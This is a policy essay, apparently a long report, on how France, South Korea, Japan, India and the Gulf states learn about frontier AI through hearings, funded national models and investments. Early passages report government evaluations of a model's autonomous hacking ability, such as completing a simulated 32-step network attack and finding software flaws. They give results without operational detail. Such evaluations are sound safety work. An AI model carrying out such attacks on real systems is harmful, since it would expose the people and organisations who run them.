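The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had used Claude Mythos Preview and published its results a month earlier. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, a level at which no model had succeeded before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one.

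AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published after the hearing, lists Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, among the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing. "Linear and predictable" is therefore a poor description of progress in hacking ability.

GPT-5.5 roughly supports Mensch's remark about another American competitor. But the day after he spoke, AISI published a test in which a newer version of Mythos beat GPT-5.5. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed the attack on the company network in six of ten attempts. In three of ten, it also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. Mensch could hardly have known this, but a government that took his answer as settled would have been out of date the next day.

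Mensch's remark about Chinese developers looks weaker. On the company network, AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time. GLM-5.2, released the month after the hearing, roughly matched Claude models released four to seven months before it, all earlier than Mythos. A Chinese company may have had a stronger private model, but Mensch didn't name one.

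### Whether other models find the same flaws

Mensch's claim about Mistral's own models is hard to check, because he named no model and described no test. AISI's two reports give no results for Mistral either. Security companies have run similar experiments with other models, though, and the results partly support him.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes a test in which the security company AISLE gave small, cheap open-weight models the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. The models recovered much of the same analysis. Semgrep, another security company, gave models less help in *Needles and haystacks*. None of them correctly identified the vulnerability when shown the entire file. They came closer when shown only the function that contained it, but still weren't reliable. They found it reliably only when given a precise description of how it worked,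 which Semgrep says AISLE had supplied.

AISLE's *System Over Model* then reported a harder test, in which a simple program used small models to scan entire codebases without being told where to look. With a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, the program repeatedly detected one of Mythos's best-known finds, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. It also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE has a commercial reason to argue that the surrounding system matters more than the model, but the confirmed bugs are good evidence for its claim.

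So Mistral's models, with good software around them, may well be able to find many of the published flaws. This is still a much smaller claim than the one the deputies probably heard. Latombe had asked how powerful Mythos was, and Mensch said only that Mistral's models could *discover* the flaws. Finding a flaw is easier once Anthropic has announced it, even if testers try not to give hints. Turning a flaw into a working attack is a further step, and The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that two of the sceptical reports leave open an advantage for Mythos there. Kimi K3's failure in the government browser tests of July 2026 also suggests such an advantage.

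Mistral has a clear interest in the answer. If Mythos is nothing special, the army loses little by refusing it and buying from Mistral, but if Mythos is far ahead, refusing it could leave flaws in French military software that someone else finds first. France might still be right to refuse, because depending on a foreign company is dangerous even when its product is good. But ministers would then have to weigh that danger against a real loss, and Mensch's answer implied that there would be hardly any.

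Anthropic had the opposite interest, since frightening stories about Mythos also advertise it, and Mensch was right to warn the deputies about that. But he and Anthropic were both sellers, so the obvious remedy was to look at independent tests.

### The pace of progress

Latombe also asked what timeline the state should plan on, and which step it must not miss. Mensch answered that American companies would use up France's spare electricity within two years, so Europe had to invest hundreds of billions immediately. He gave no date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, or for any other milestone in what models can do. O gave no dates either at his hearing the next day, though he compared AI's importance to that of steam and electricity and doubted that Europe would keep up.

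Mensch did tell the deputies how Mistral's work had recently changed. Its engineers no longer wrote code but described what they wanted to AI agents. Only in the previous six months or so had it become possible to give an agent a task that lasted a whole day. Mistral was spending the equivalent of 10 per cent of its payroll on AI, and he thought its productivity had doubled in those six months. A public laboratory that makes little use of agents couldn't have told the deputies this. Mensch didn't explain how Mistral had measured the doubling, and he admitted that it wasn't an economic study. Still, officials should have wondered how much agents were raising productivity at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had better ones.

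He described the pace of AI differently depending on the subject. He said it was moving so fast in the economy that the situation was explosive, with jobs disappearing and fights over electricity. In hacking, where a competitor led, he said progress was linear and predictable. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a steady trend can also be steep. But a minister who heard both might conclude that France should hurry to buy AI and needn't worry much about what the best models could do.

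Mensch has made stronger claims outside parliament. *Solidifier des monopoles* (franceinfo, 2026) reports that in June he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting regulation to stop others from catching up. *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (Journal du Net, 2026) reports that in October he said on the radio that Mistral was only a few months from catching up with the American companies, and that he played down apocalyptic risks. Mistral's new model was then far behind the leaders on independent tests. Ministers hear such claims too, and he made them without being under oath or facing follow-up questions.

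### The AI Act

In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the most general models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral wanted something similar, and one of its co-founders had recently been a minister, so the company may have shaped France's position.

The hearings show Mistral's opinion of the Act much more clearly than its influence on the government. O told the inquiry that the original draft had been broadly satisfactory, but that after the open letter on AI risks that Elon Musk signed, the Commission hurriedly decided to regulate large models themselves rather than their uses. Mistral had made its scepticism known at the time. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, pointed out that O had been in government when work on the Act began and at Mistral when it ended. O replied that his views hadn't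 changed "one iota" and offered to send her quotations. If so, the government may have held these views before Mistral existed. It would take the ministry's correspondence and meeting records from the autumn of 2023 to tell whether the company changed the government's position, hardened it or agreed with it.

O also made an important mistake in his testimony when he said that developers must ask for authorisation once the computing power used to train a model passes a certain level. The Act as adopted in 2024 doesn't require this. If training takes more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. O said the threshold was no problem for Mistral but would hurt small new companies. However, a small company would have to use more computing power than the whole Apertus run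 to reach the threshold, whereas Mistral Large 4 is probably close to it.

Mensch also complained about regulation, but he quantified the burden. Mistral, a company of 1,000, has a five-person compliance team that deals with data protection, copyright and the AI Act. He called this tiresome but manageable. That figure is more useful to a regulator than O's general remark that companies spend all their time paying lawyers.

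### What a champion offers anyway

Mistral is worth listening to even though it has something to sell, because nearly everyone who knows how to train a large model works for a company that sells one. Mensch told the deputies that he and his co-founders had started Mistral because their experience at large American companies convinced them that an oligopoly was forming. That experience was three years old by the time of the hearing, so it is a poor guide to how those companies work now, but few civil servants have anything comparable.

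He also explained things that the deputies would have struggled to learn elsewhere. For example, developers at first paid people to rate a model's answers, but since about 2023 or 2024 they have relied more on environments, which are programs that run the model's code and check whether it works. The people they still hire often have doctorates. This is useful for a ministry to know if it still thinks of AI training as low-paid clickwork.

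Testifying under oath probably made him more careful. He described Mistral's part in Campus IA as very minor, when he could have claimed more credit for the €35 billion project, and said that American venture capital funds held less than 30 per cent of Mistral. Asked whether AI companies' revenue yet justified their investment, he said not completely. Statements like these deserve extra weight because they don't benefit the speaker. O also made one when he supported strict rules on AI for children, even though his new company sells educational AI to parents and the rules would be bad for his business.

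But an oath only deters lying, and most bad advice doesn't involve lying. Mensch may sincerely believe that Mythos is mostly marketing. He can also avoid a question by answering a different one. When Latombe asked whether Chinese developers could catch up by distilling other companies' models, Mensch described how Mistral distils its own large models into cheaper ones, and said this didn't allow anyone to make up lost time. Several Chinese companies seem to have made up quite a lot of lost time, partly by distilling other companies' models.

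### Correcting for the bias

France already has most of what it needs to test the claim about Mistral's models. AMIAD's engineers can run them on military computers. They could collect flaws that software makers have found but not yet announced, give each model the complete code without hints, and count how many flaws it finds, how many false alarms it raises and how often it can build a working attack. Running the best open-weight models through the same test would show whether Mistral is the right supplier. France could do all of this without anyone's permission, but to include Mythos it would need access to the model or help from a government that has access.

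More simply, the deputies could have asked in writing which Mistral model found the flaws, whether it saw the whole program, and whether anyone had told it what to look for. Chatelain asked the ministers for a written note on data protection law a week later, so the deputies knew how to make such a request. A standing technical adviser to the committee, with no stake in any AI company, might have noticed that Latombe's question had gone unanswered and told the deputies at the time.

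The ban on tools such as ChatGPT also needs an exception for people whose job is to compare models. They can test the models on invented documents, so no state secrets would be exposed. Without this exception, the officials who decide what to buy will know the national champion's product well but will learn about its competitors' products mainly from the champion itself.

All this depends on having skilled people inside the state. Amiel told the inquiry that the government would bring several hundred digital jobs in-house from 2027, particularly in cybersecurity and AI, and that he would review pay. At the state's financial computing agency, each euro spent on salaries had saved two on contractors. He said that he had little trouble attracting bright young specialists, but that many left after a few years. Mistral is an obvious next employer for those who work on AI, and someone who hopes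 to work there soon may be reluctant to report that its models missed half the flaws.

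## Japan, India and South Korea: what ministries learn from the models they fund

French deputies could only ask Mistral for information, and Mensch could leave a question unanswered. A ministry that pays for a model can require answers as a condition of funding. Applicants have to explain what they want to build, how many chips they need and why they expect to succeed. Once the work starts, the ministry can demand reports, inspect the accounts and test the results. South Korea, Japan and India all pay for models, and South Korea goes furthest by making the teams compete and dropping the weakest.

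### South Korea's competition

South Korea's science ministry launched its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project in June 2025. Fifteen groups applied, and in August the ministry chose five, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The target was at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The ministry planned to test the teams about every six months and narrow them to two, concentrating its chips on those still in the project.

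In January 2026 the South Korean ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI, then gave a vacant place to Motif Technologies, a small start-up. Motif lost the place in August. The other three teams are now in the third round. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the ministry expects to choose the final two in February 2027.

The ministry has learned what chips cost by supplying them. Each team gets about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the third round. Choi Dong-won, who runs AI infrastructure policy at the ministry, put the cost of renting them for six months at about 40 billion won per team, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. That is about $6.80 per chip per hour, which the ministry can compare with any company's quote.

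The ministry can also work out how much computation the chips can perform. At the speed SK Telecom reached with A.X K2, 1,000 chips running for six months would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is slightly less than the estimate for Mistral Large 4, and a team would use part of it for experiments. The ministry could therefore have calculated before the round began that no team would come near the Californian threshold.

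### The dispute over training from scratch

The competition was for models that Koreans had trained themselves, so a fine-tuned foreign model didn't qualify. But a modern model has several parts, and the rules were unclear on whether a team had to train all of them. Two disputes at the start of 2026 forced the ministry to decide.

In one of them, the head of another Korean AI company accused Upstage of deriving its 100-billion-parameter model from a Chinese one, GLM-4.5-Air. His evidence was that certain parameters in the two models were very similar. These were scaling factors, which developers usually set to 1 at the start of training and which tend to stay positive. Even unrelated models can look alike on this measure. If two independent lists of numbers have the same average μ and the same standard deviation σ, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction,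 is roughly

μ² / (μ² + σ²).

With an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, this comes to 0.99. Upstage invited critics to a public session and showed them its training logs and intermediate versions of the model. The accuser apologised for not checking more carefully.

Naver's case was harder. Its model could also interpret images, and the component that converts images into numbers for the language model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver argued that it had built the language model itself and that using a proven component for images was sensible. The ministry decided that developers could use published designs and open-source software but had to train the weights from scratch. It therefore eliminated Naver, although the company's scores would have been high enough to keep it in.

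The ministry learned from this that a finished model is poor evidence of how its developer made it. Training logs and intermediate versions are much better, and a ministry can require every team to hand them over from the start. The ministry also learned how much it depended on outsiders, since independent engineers raised both problems in public before it ruled on them.

The rule has a large gap, because a team can start from blank weights and still train its model on text generated by a foreign model, as SK Telecom did for some of its training examples. Comparing weights won't reveal this, since distillation copies a model's behaviour without copying its parameters. Officials who went through the argument should at least quickly understand why American companies struggle to prove that a competitor has distilled their models.

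### What the second round measured

For the August decision, the ministry combined three kinds of scores. It published the averages but not each team's scores, because it feared that people would misread small differences and that this would harm the companies.

| Criterion | Maximum | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
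| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and 15 from tests by the NIA, a government agency. Members of the public awarded 10 of the user points. The ministry chose 200 people at random from about 1,400 volunteers, and 185 took part. A different team came first on each criterion.

Motif scored 47 on the index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, but received the lowest total, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. If the ministry simply took a quarter of each index score, Motif's lead over LG was worth four points out of 100, which a poor result with users could cancel out. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, said that Motif's technology was world-class but that its model had done less well on usability. Motif objected, and the ministry rejected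 the objection in September.

Those involved learned that a model can clearly beat its rivals on a respected benchmark and still please people less, which is useful to remember when an American company announces a record score. The ministry also faced accusations that developers had tuned their models to the tests. It asked Artificial Analysis, which replied that it had found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting. This was a reasonable step, but Artificial Analysis was judging whether its own index had been gamed, and a second tester would have been more convincing.

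The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". He may well be right, but it is awkward that the ministry had already used the system to end a company's funding.

### The trouble with 95 per cent

How close South Korea is to its target of 95 per cent of the leading models' performance depends heavily on the test. iNews24's *AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임* (2026) reports that Um Yeol, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, told executives in November 2026 that the best American model scored 63 on the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model 60 and the best Korean model 47. On that index, the Korean model had reached 75 per cent of the American score and the Chinese model 95 per cent.

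Um's figures appear to come from a version of the index that Artificial Analysis had replaced a few weeks earlier. When the new version came out, the best Chinese model scored 46 points and the best American one 58, so the change of test alone had lowered China's score to 79 per cent of the American one.

Korea's 47 also matches the August score of Motif 3, so the model that the head of AI policy cited as proof of the country's progress was probably the one his ministry had just eliminated. He was right that a clear gap remained, but his numbers would have led his audience, who make investment decisions, to think that China had almost caught up. After a year of arguing about benchmarks, his ministry might have been expected to notice that the numbers were misleading.

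### Why the ministry changed course

In September 2026 the ministry proposed a separate project to build a frontier model, with about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money and a similar amount from private investors. Ryu explained the decision at a press briefing on 2 October, according to ZDNet Korea's *독파모 끝까지 간다* (2026). Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April had made the ministry wonder whether to continue on the same path. It consulted companies and experts until mid-June, and they agreed that competition in AI had moved to a different level. The ministry concluded that the existing project was too small a response.

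*류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026) reports that, at the same briefing, Ryu said the ministry had asked whether it could close the gap by keeping the elimination rounds and handing out more chips. The common answer was that it should stop spreading its resources and concentrate them. Ryu thought 1,000 chips per team would never be enough. He called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and hoped instead to come close to the best Chinese open models.

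This is the clearest case in the three countries of a programme influencing a decision about the frontier. The programme gave the ministry several teams that had recently trained large models and could explain what had held them back. It also gave the ministry its own record of what 1,000 chips had produced. But it was an American company's announcement that alarmed the ministry. The Korean teams could not have warned it about Mythos because none of them had seen the model.

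The advice also came partly from companies that might receive the new money, but a simple calculation supports it. At the speed SK Telecom reached on B200 chips, 1,000 chips would need almost six years to reach California's threshold. The new project is meant to have 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips, which would take at most about seven months, and less if they are faster. Spending figures also support Ryu's modesty about American companies. Even with the private contribution, the project would have about $7 billion, while Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in a single quarter.

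Two figures in the budget deserve scrutiny. 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, gives 3.85 trillion won for the 10,000 chips, which is about $290,000 each, or nearly five years' rent for one of the B200s in the competition. Either the sum also covers buildings, electricity and several years of operation, or the ministry is paying a lot. The ministry has also set aside 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data, or roughly $600 per million tokens. Mensch told the French deputies that Mistral sells a million tokens of generated text for €3. The ministry's price makes sense only if experts write much of the material or the government has to license it. The ministry's experience with the competition should help here, since it knows what chips rent for and its teams know how quickly good Korean text runs out.

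Bae defended the new project at a parliamentary audit on 6 October by saying that AI had advanced faster than the government first expected, iNews24 reports. Um made the same point a month later. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, had already dismissed this kind of explanation in September. He wrote that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the project began, and "what was lacking was our strategy." Han has a point, because the leading models were clearly improving quickly in mid-2025, and a target set as a fixed percentage of their performance was always going to be hard to reach. Ryu says the ministry expected the target to move from the start and adjusted the tests accordingly. It did adjust the tests, but the number of chips per team was evidently based on an expectation of slower progress.

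It is hard to tell how much the ministry's own staff contributed to the decision. At the audit Bae said that he had proposed the frontier project himself and then discussed it with the finance authorities and the president's office. When another member, Park Jeong-ha, asked for the records of those meetings, Bae answered that the project was still at the ideas stage and that some minutes had not been written up (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*). Bae ran LG AI Research until he became minister in 2025, so he may have brought much of his judgement from industry. That is an advantage for the state but has little to do with the programme. He also oversees a competition in which his former employer is one of three remaining teams.

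Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It cut spending from a new fund by 6.4 trillion won (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). The frontier project was supposed to get its money from that fund. After the vote, the budget for AI was 9.4 trillion won (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*), the same as the science ministry's original request, so most of the project has probably survived.

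### Japan's two ministries

Japan's knowledge is split between ministries. The science ministry, MEXT, funds LLM-jp, the open research project at the National Institute of Informatics. The industry ministry, METI, funds companies to build models, first through a scheme named GENIAC and now mainly through a new company, Noetra.

METI started GENIAC in February 2024 with NEDO, the agency that manages much of its research funding. The scheme pays for part of the computing power each team uses in a project lasting about half a year. It supported ten projects in its first round, about twenty in the second and 24 in the third, and it brings the teams together to exchange experience. No team has to be eliminated for another to continue, so participants are probably more willing to discuss failed runs than they would be if they feared losing their chips.

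From three rounds of applications, METI could see which industries wanted their own models, how much computing they asked for and how those requests changed. It can learn less about each project, because the projects last only half a year and receive small sums. American cloud companies supplied much of the computing. Their engineers helped the teams run large jobs and presumably learned as much about common failures as NEDO did.

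LLM-jp gives its ministry, MEXT, more detail, down to the training schedule. But the project publishes nearly everything, so an official in Seoul or Delhi can read much the same material. MEXT's advantage is that it can ask the writers to explain it. The benefit to METI, which has to make the decision about a trillion yen, is less clear.

### Noetra

METI expects to spend up to ¥1 trillion (about $6 billion) on a national foundation model over several years, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. On 30 June 2026, METI chose Noetra to build it. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026) puts the initial grant at ¥387.3 billion. That grant is about 130 times the sum MEXT requested in 2023 for the project behind LLM-jp.

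Noetra is a company set up to develop a Japanese multimodal foundation model. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda are its core members, and 44 companies and organisations have invested in it. According to its announcement, published by NEC as *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026), Noetra will start with a language model that can reason, from the financial year ending in March 2027. It plans a model that handles text, images, video and audio together by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical space well enough to control machines by fiscal 2030. It will begin on computers that Japanese companies already operate. Its own cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips is due to open in June 2028, by which time Nvidia will probably be selling a newer chip.

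Japan has deliberately avoided competing directly with American and Chinese companies. yam News' *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) describes its focus on robots and factories as a response to the huge sums those companies have put into general language models and cybersecurity. The choice is sensible, since Japan has a strong manufacturing industry and a shortage of workers. But Japan did not need any experience of training models to make it, because the American companies' lead was obvious.

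The plan depends on an unstated assumption that American and Chinese general models will still not be good at controlling robots by about 2030, or that manufacturers will refuse to give foreign companies their data. METI will learn from Noetra's progress reports whether Noetra is on schedule, but it would have to test foreign models on the same robots every few months to learn whether the opportunity still exists.

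Noetra may give the Japanese state direct access to people who have worked on a large AI project, which the Korean competition doesn't. Its engineers include people on secondment from the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute under METI. A company could hire them before they return. If they do go back to AIST after two or three years, they will bring experience of a project with tens of thousands of chips, including details that never appear in reports. They will be researchers rather than officials, but METI will be able to ask them questions without a contract or a parliamentary inquiry.

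### SoftBank's stake in OpenAI

SoftBank is unusual among these companies in owning a large stake in a frontier developer. It held about 11 per cent of OpenAI at the end of 2025 and agreed in February 2026 to invest another $30 billion. It is also OpenAI's partner in the Stargate data centres and in a joint company that sells OpenAI's products to Japanese businesses. Hironobu Tamba, Noetra's chief executive, came from SoftBank, where he ran the subsidiary that builds Japanese language models.

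SoftBank is, in principle, an unusually well-connected adviser for METI. It must know a good deal about OpenAI's finances and the cost of building the largest data centres, and it may hear about products before they come out. But an investor normally has to keep such information confidential, and METI's grant to Noetra gives the ministry no right to what SoftBank knows about OpenAI. At most, SoftBank's staff can give better-informed answers to general questions, such as whether a quoted price for a gigawatt is plausible.

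SoftBank's conflict of interest is more certain. It gains when OpenAI's value rises, so it has reason to encourage ministers to believe in rapid progress and to buy a lot of computing power. It also earns money when Japanese companies use OpenAI's models, so it has less reason than Sony or Honda to want a Japanese model that could replace OpenAI's. A national project that concentrates on robots and leaves general office work to others suits SoftBank well. That doesn't mean SoftBank arranged it, because the industrial argument for robots is good on its own. But METI can't easily tell whether SoftBank's advice reflects its judgement or its interest, and the person giving the advice may not know either.

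METI also can't learn about OpenAI's competitors, such as Anthropic, from SoftBank's stake. On balance, it should treat the stake mainly as a conflict of interest, though one that brings some useful knowledge about costs. It could ask SoftBank to declare its interest whenever the company advises on foreign AI, and put the questions it asks SoftBank to NEC and AIST as well.

### India

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years. It invited proposals for national models in 2025, received more than 500, and eventually chose twelve teams. The best known are Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, and BharatGen, a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

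A government can learn a lot about its country's AI ambitions from five hundred proposals. They show which languages and industries people consider neglected, and how many applicants have a realistic idea of what a model costs. The unit that runs the mission is part of the electronics and IT ministry, and an expert committee helps it choose among the proposals.

Sarvam received 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. In February 2026 it presented two models that it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Both are mixtures of experts, and they use about 2.4 billion and 10.3 billion parameters for each token. Sarvam trained the smaller one on 16 trillion tokens and the larger one on 12 trillion. By the rule of thumb, that makes

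6 × (2.4 × 10^9 × 16 × 10^12 + 10.3 × 10^9 × 12 × 10^12) ≈ 10^24 operations,

roughly half as much as SK Telecom used for A.X K1.

This total is surprisingly small. If Sarvam's chips had run as fast as SK Telecom's, they could have performed nearly twenty times as many operations in six months. Even at half that speed, the two final runs would account for only a tenth of the allocation. There are innocent explanations, such as chips arriving in stages, time spent on post-training, and the unpublished experiments that every team runs. The ministry paid for the hours, so it is well placed to find out which of these applies. The answer would be more useful to the next team than another benchmark score, because they could use it to work out how much computing to request for each unit they expect to use in the final run.

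Sarvam's results were good for that amount of compute. Sarvam reported that its larger model performed about as well on general knowledge and mathematics as open-weight models of similar size, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The model got 98.6 per cent right on Math500, a set of competition problems. But nearly every strong model scored above 95 per cent by then, so the test no longer showed which strong models were better. An official who saw only this score might think that India had reached the frontier.

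BharatGen has moved more slowly. Its first text model, Param-1, had 2.9 billion parameters and handled Hindi and English, and its developers compared it with foreign models of about that size. Param2, which followed in February 2026, has 17 billion parameters and covers 22 Indian languages. The mission has promised BharatGen almost ₹1,000 crore to work towards a model with a trillion parameters, about sixty times as many. Officials will need to judge at each stage whether the team is ready for the next one. They could start by studying the problems that SK Telecom and the Apertus team had with much smaller increases in model size.

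The Indian finance ministry's *Economic Survey 2025–26* devotes a chapter to AI. It recommends a bottom-up approach, with small models for particular tasks, rather than trying to match the largest American ones, because of the shortage of capital, chips and energy and the needs of Indian users. The survey also warns that AI investment funded by heavy borrowing could contribute to a financial crisis, in a scenario it considers 10 to 20 per cent likely.

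The survey reaches its conclusions about frontier AI as an economist would, mainly from prices and balance sheets. It is unlikely to have drawn on Sarvam's experience, because it came out in January 2026, three weeks before Sarvam presented its models. Sarvam's work could now be used to test the survey's recommendation. It suggests that a capable medium-sized model costs less than many people feared, which supports the survey's preference for modest models but weakens its argument that India can't afford to train its own.

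### Where the ministries look

Ministries in all three countries fund domestic models and focus their attention on them. They know in detail how their own teams compare with each other, but much less about the American models they want to catch up with or avoid competing with. For those, they mostly rely on the same public announcements and benchmark scores as everyone else. South Korea's ministry therefore needed Anthropic to tell it that the AI race had changed.

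Of the three programmes, only South Korea's visibly changed a decision about the frontier, because it used elimination rounds. These force officials to read the results, since somebody will object to them. When a grant ends in a report, officials can file the report without forming an opinion. But elimination rounds also reward teams for hiding their difficulties, and the ministry lost its closest link with the developer of its highest-scoring model when it dropped Motif.

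South Korea could learn far more from its next round for very little money. The 185 members of the public who tried the Korean models could also try GPT-6 Astra, Claude and the best Chinese open model without knowing which was which, and the NIA could run its own tests on all of them. Repeating this every six months would show the ministry how large the gap was between the Korean and leading models on Korean tasks, and whether it was growing. In 2026, it would also have shown Um, before he spoke, that the size of the gap depended on the test.

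## The Gulf states as model builders, investors and hosts

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia train national models, as South Korea, Japan and India do. They also own shares in American AI developers and provide land and electricity for American data centres. South Korea's science ministry learned about Mythos from Anthropic's announcement. By then, an Abu Dhabi fund was already one of Anthropic's larger investors. If governments can buy early knowledge of frontier AI, the Gulf states should have it.

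### Falcon, K2 and ALLaM

The UAE started early. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-40B in May 2023 and Falcon-180B that September. It trained both from scratch, and each briefly led the ranking of open models on the website Hugging Face. The larger model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb comes to 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, released six months earlier, is 2.1 × 10^25. TII was therefore within a factor of six of the frontier in training compute, closer than almost any national team has been since.

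TII then turned to smaller models. The largest in its Falcon-H1 family, from May 2025, has 34 billion parameters. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, kept training larger ones. It trained the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2, released in December 2025, on 12 trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10^24 operations. That is only a third more than the total for Falcon-180B, while the largest known American run had grown to about a hundred times K2-V2's total.

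Some of the experience from 2023 has also left the country. TII rented its chips from Amazon's cloud, so Amazon's engineers kept the machines running. Three of the researchers behind the first Falcon models left that year to found Adaptive ML.

K2 Think, MBZUAI's other well-known model, shows why launch claims need checking. In September 2025 the university and G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, said the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model matched models more than 20 times its size. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon objected that some of the test questions also appeared in its training data, and that the developers had compared its best of three attempts with other models' single attempts. K2 Think was also built on Alibaba's Qwen, which was awkward because the UAE had promised Washington that it would cut its AI ties with China. A new version in January 2026 used K2-V2 instead.

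Saudi Arabia's ALLaM began at SDAIA, the government's data and AI authority. In 2024 SDAIA described versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters that started from Meta's Llama 2, and another 7-billion-parameter version that it trained from scratch. The team added Arabic tokens to Llama's tokenizer and found that the model could learn Arabic without losing its English. AI Singapore postponed expanding the tokenizer for its latest models, so the two teams could learn from each other.

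The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN in May 2025, and the company now owns ALLaM. That August, HUMAIN put a version with 34 billion parameters into its chatbot. It has since added computers and business software, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

All these models are presumably even further behind the leading ones than Mistral's are, so their builders can teach their governments about methods and costs but not about OpenAI's next release.

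### How near the engineers are to power

In the UAE, very few people stand between a model's builders and the country's rulers. TII belongs to a state research council whose secretary-general, Faisal Al Bannai, advises the president. Since January 2024 he has also sat on Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. Other members include Peng Xiao, who runs G42, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the sovereign fund Mubadala and chairs MBZUAI's board.

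Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs the council. He also controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). 卜 reports in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资* that he chairs MGX, the investment firm that holds the American shares. The council is where builders, investors and hosts meet, although Nandlall notes that the UAE has had a dedicated AI ministry since 2017.

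France had to summon Mistral's chief executive to a hearing to question him, whereas Sheikh Tahnoon could take a question that came up at MGX to a K2 engineer the same afternoon. The council's discussions are not public, so outsiders do not know whether he does this. An engineer may also hesitate to tell the most powerful man in the country's AI industry that the national model is years behind.

Saudi Arabia has moved its model, ALLaM, further from the civil service. The team that builds it used to work for a government authority and now works for a company, HUMAIN. Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, reports that the PIF keeps 51 per cent of HUMAIN and the oil company Aramco holds the rest. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs HUMAIN, so its managers have easy access to the top of the state. But HUMAIN is also preparing for a possible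 stock-market listing, which would give it the same reason as France's Mistral to talk up its products.

### Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Abu Dhabi launched MGX in 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) and Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, between them give its main investments in frontier developers in 2026:

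| Month | Developer | Size of the whole round | MGX's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | xAI | $20 billion | Participant |
| February | Anthropic | $30 billion | Co-leader |
| March | OpenAI | $122 billion | Co-leader |
| May | Anthropic | $65 billion | Participant |
| November | Anthropic (stock-market listing) | not given | Added to its stake |

In March 2024, a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, paid about $500 million for Anthropic shares sold by the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In March 2026, MGX added to its stake in OpenAI for the fifth time.

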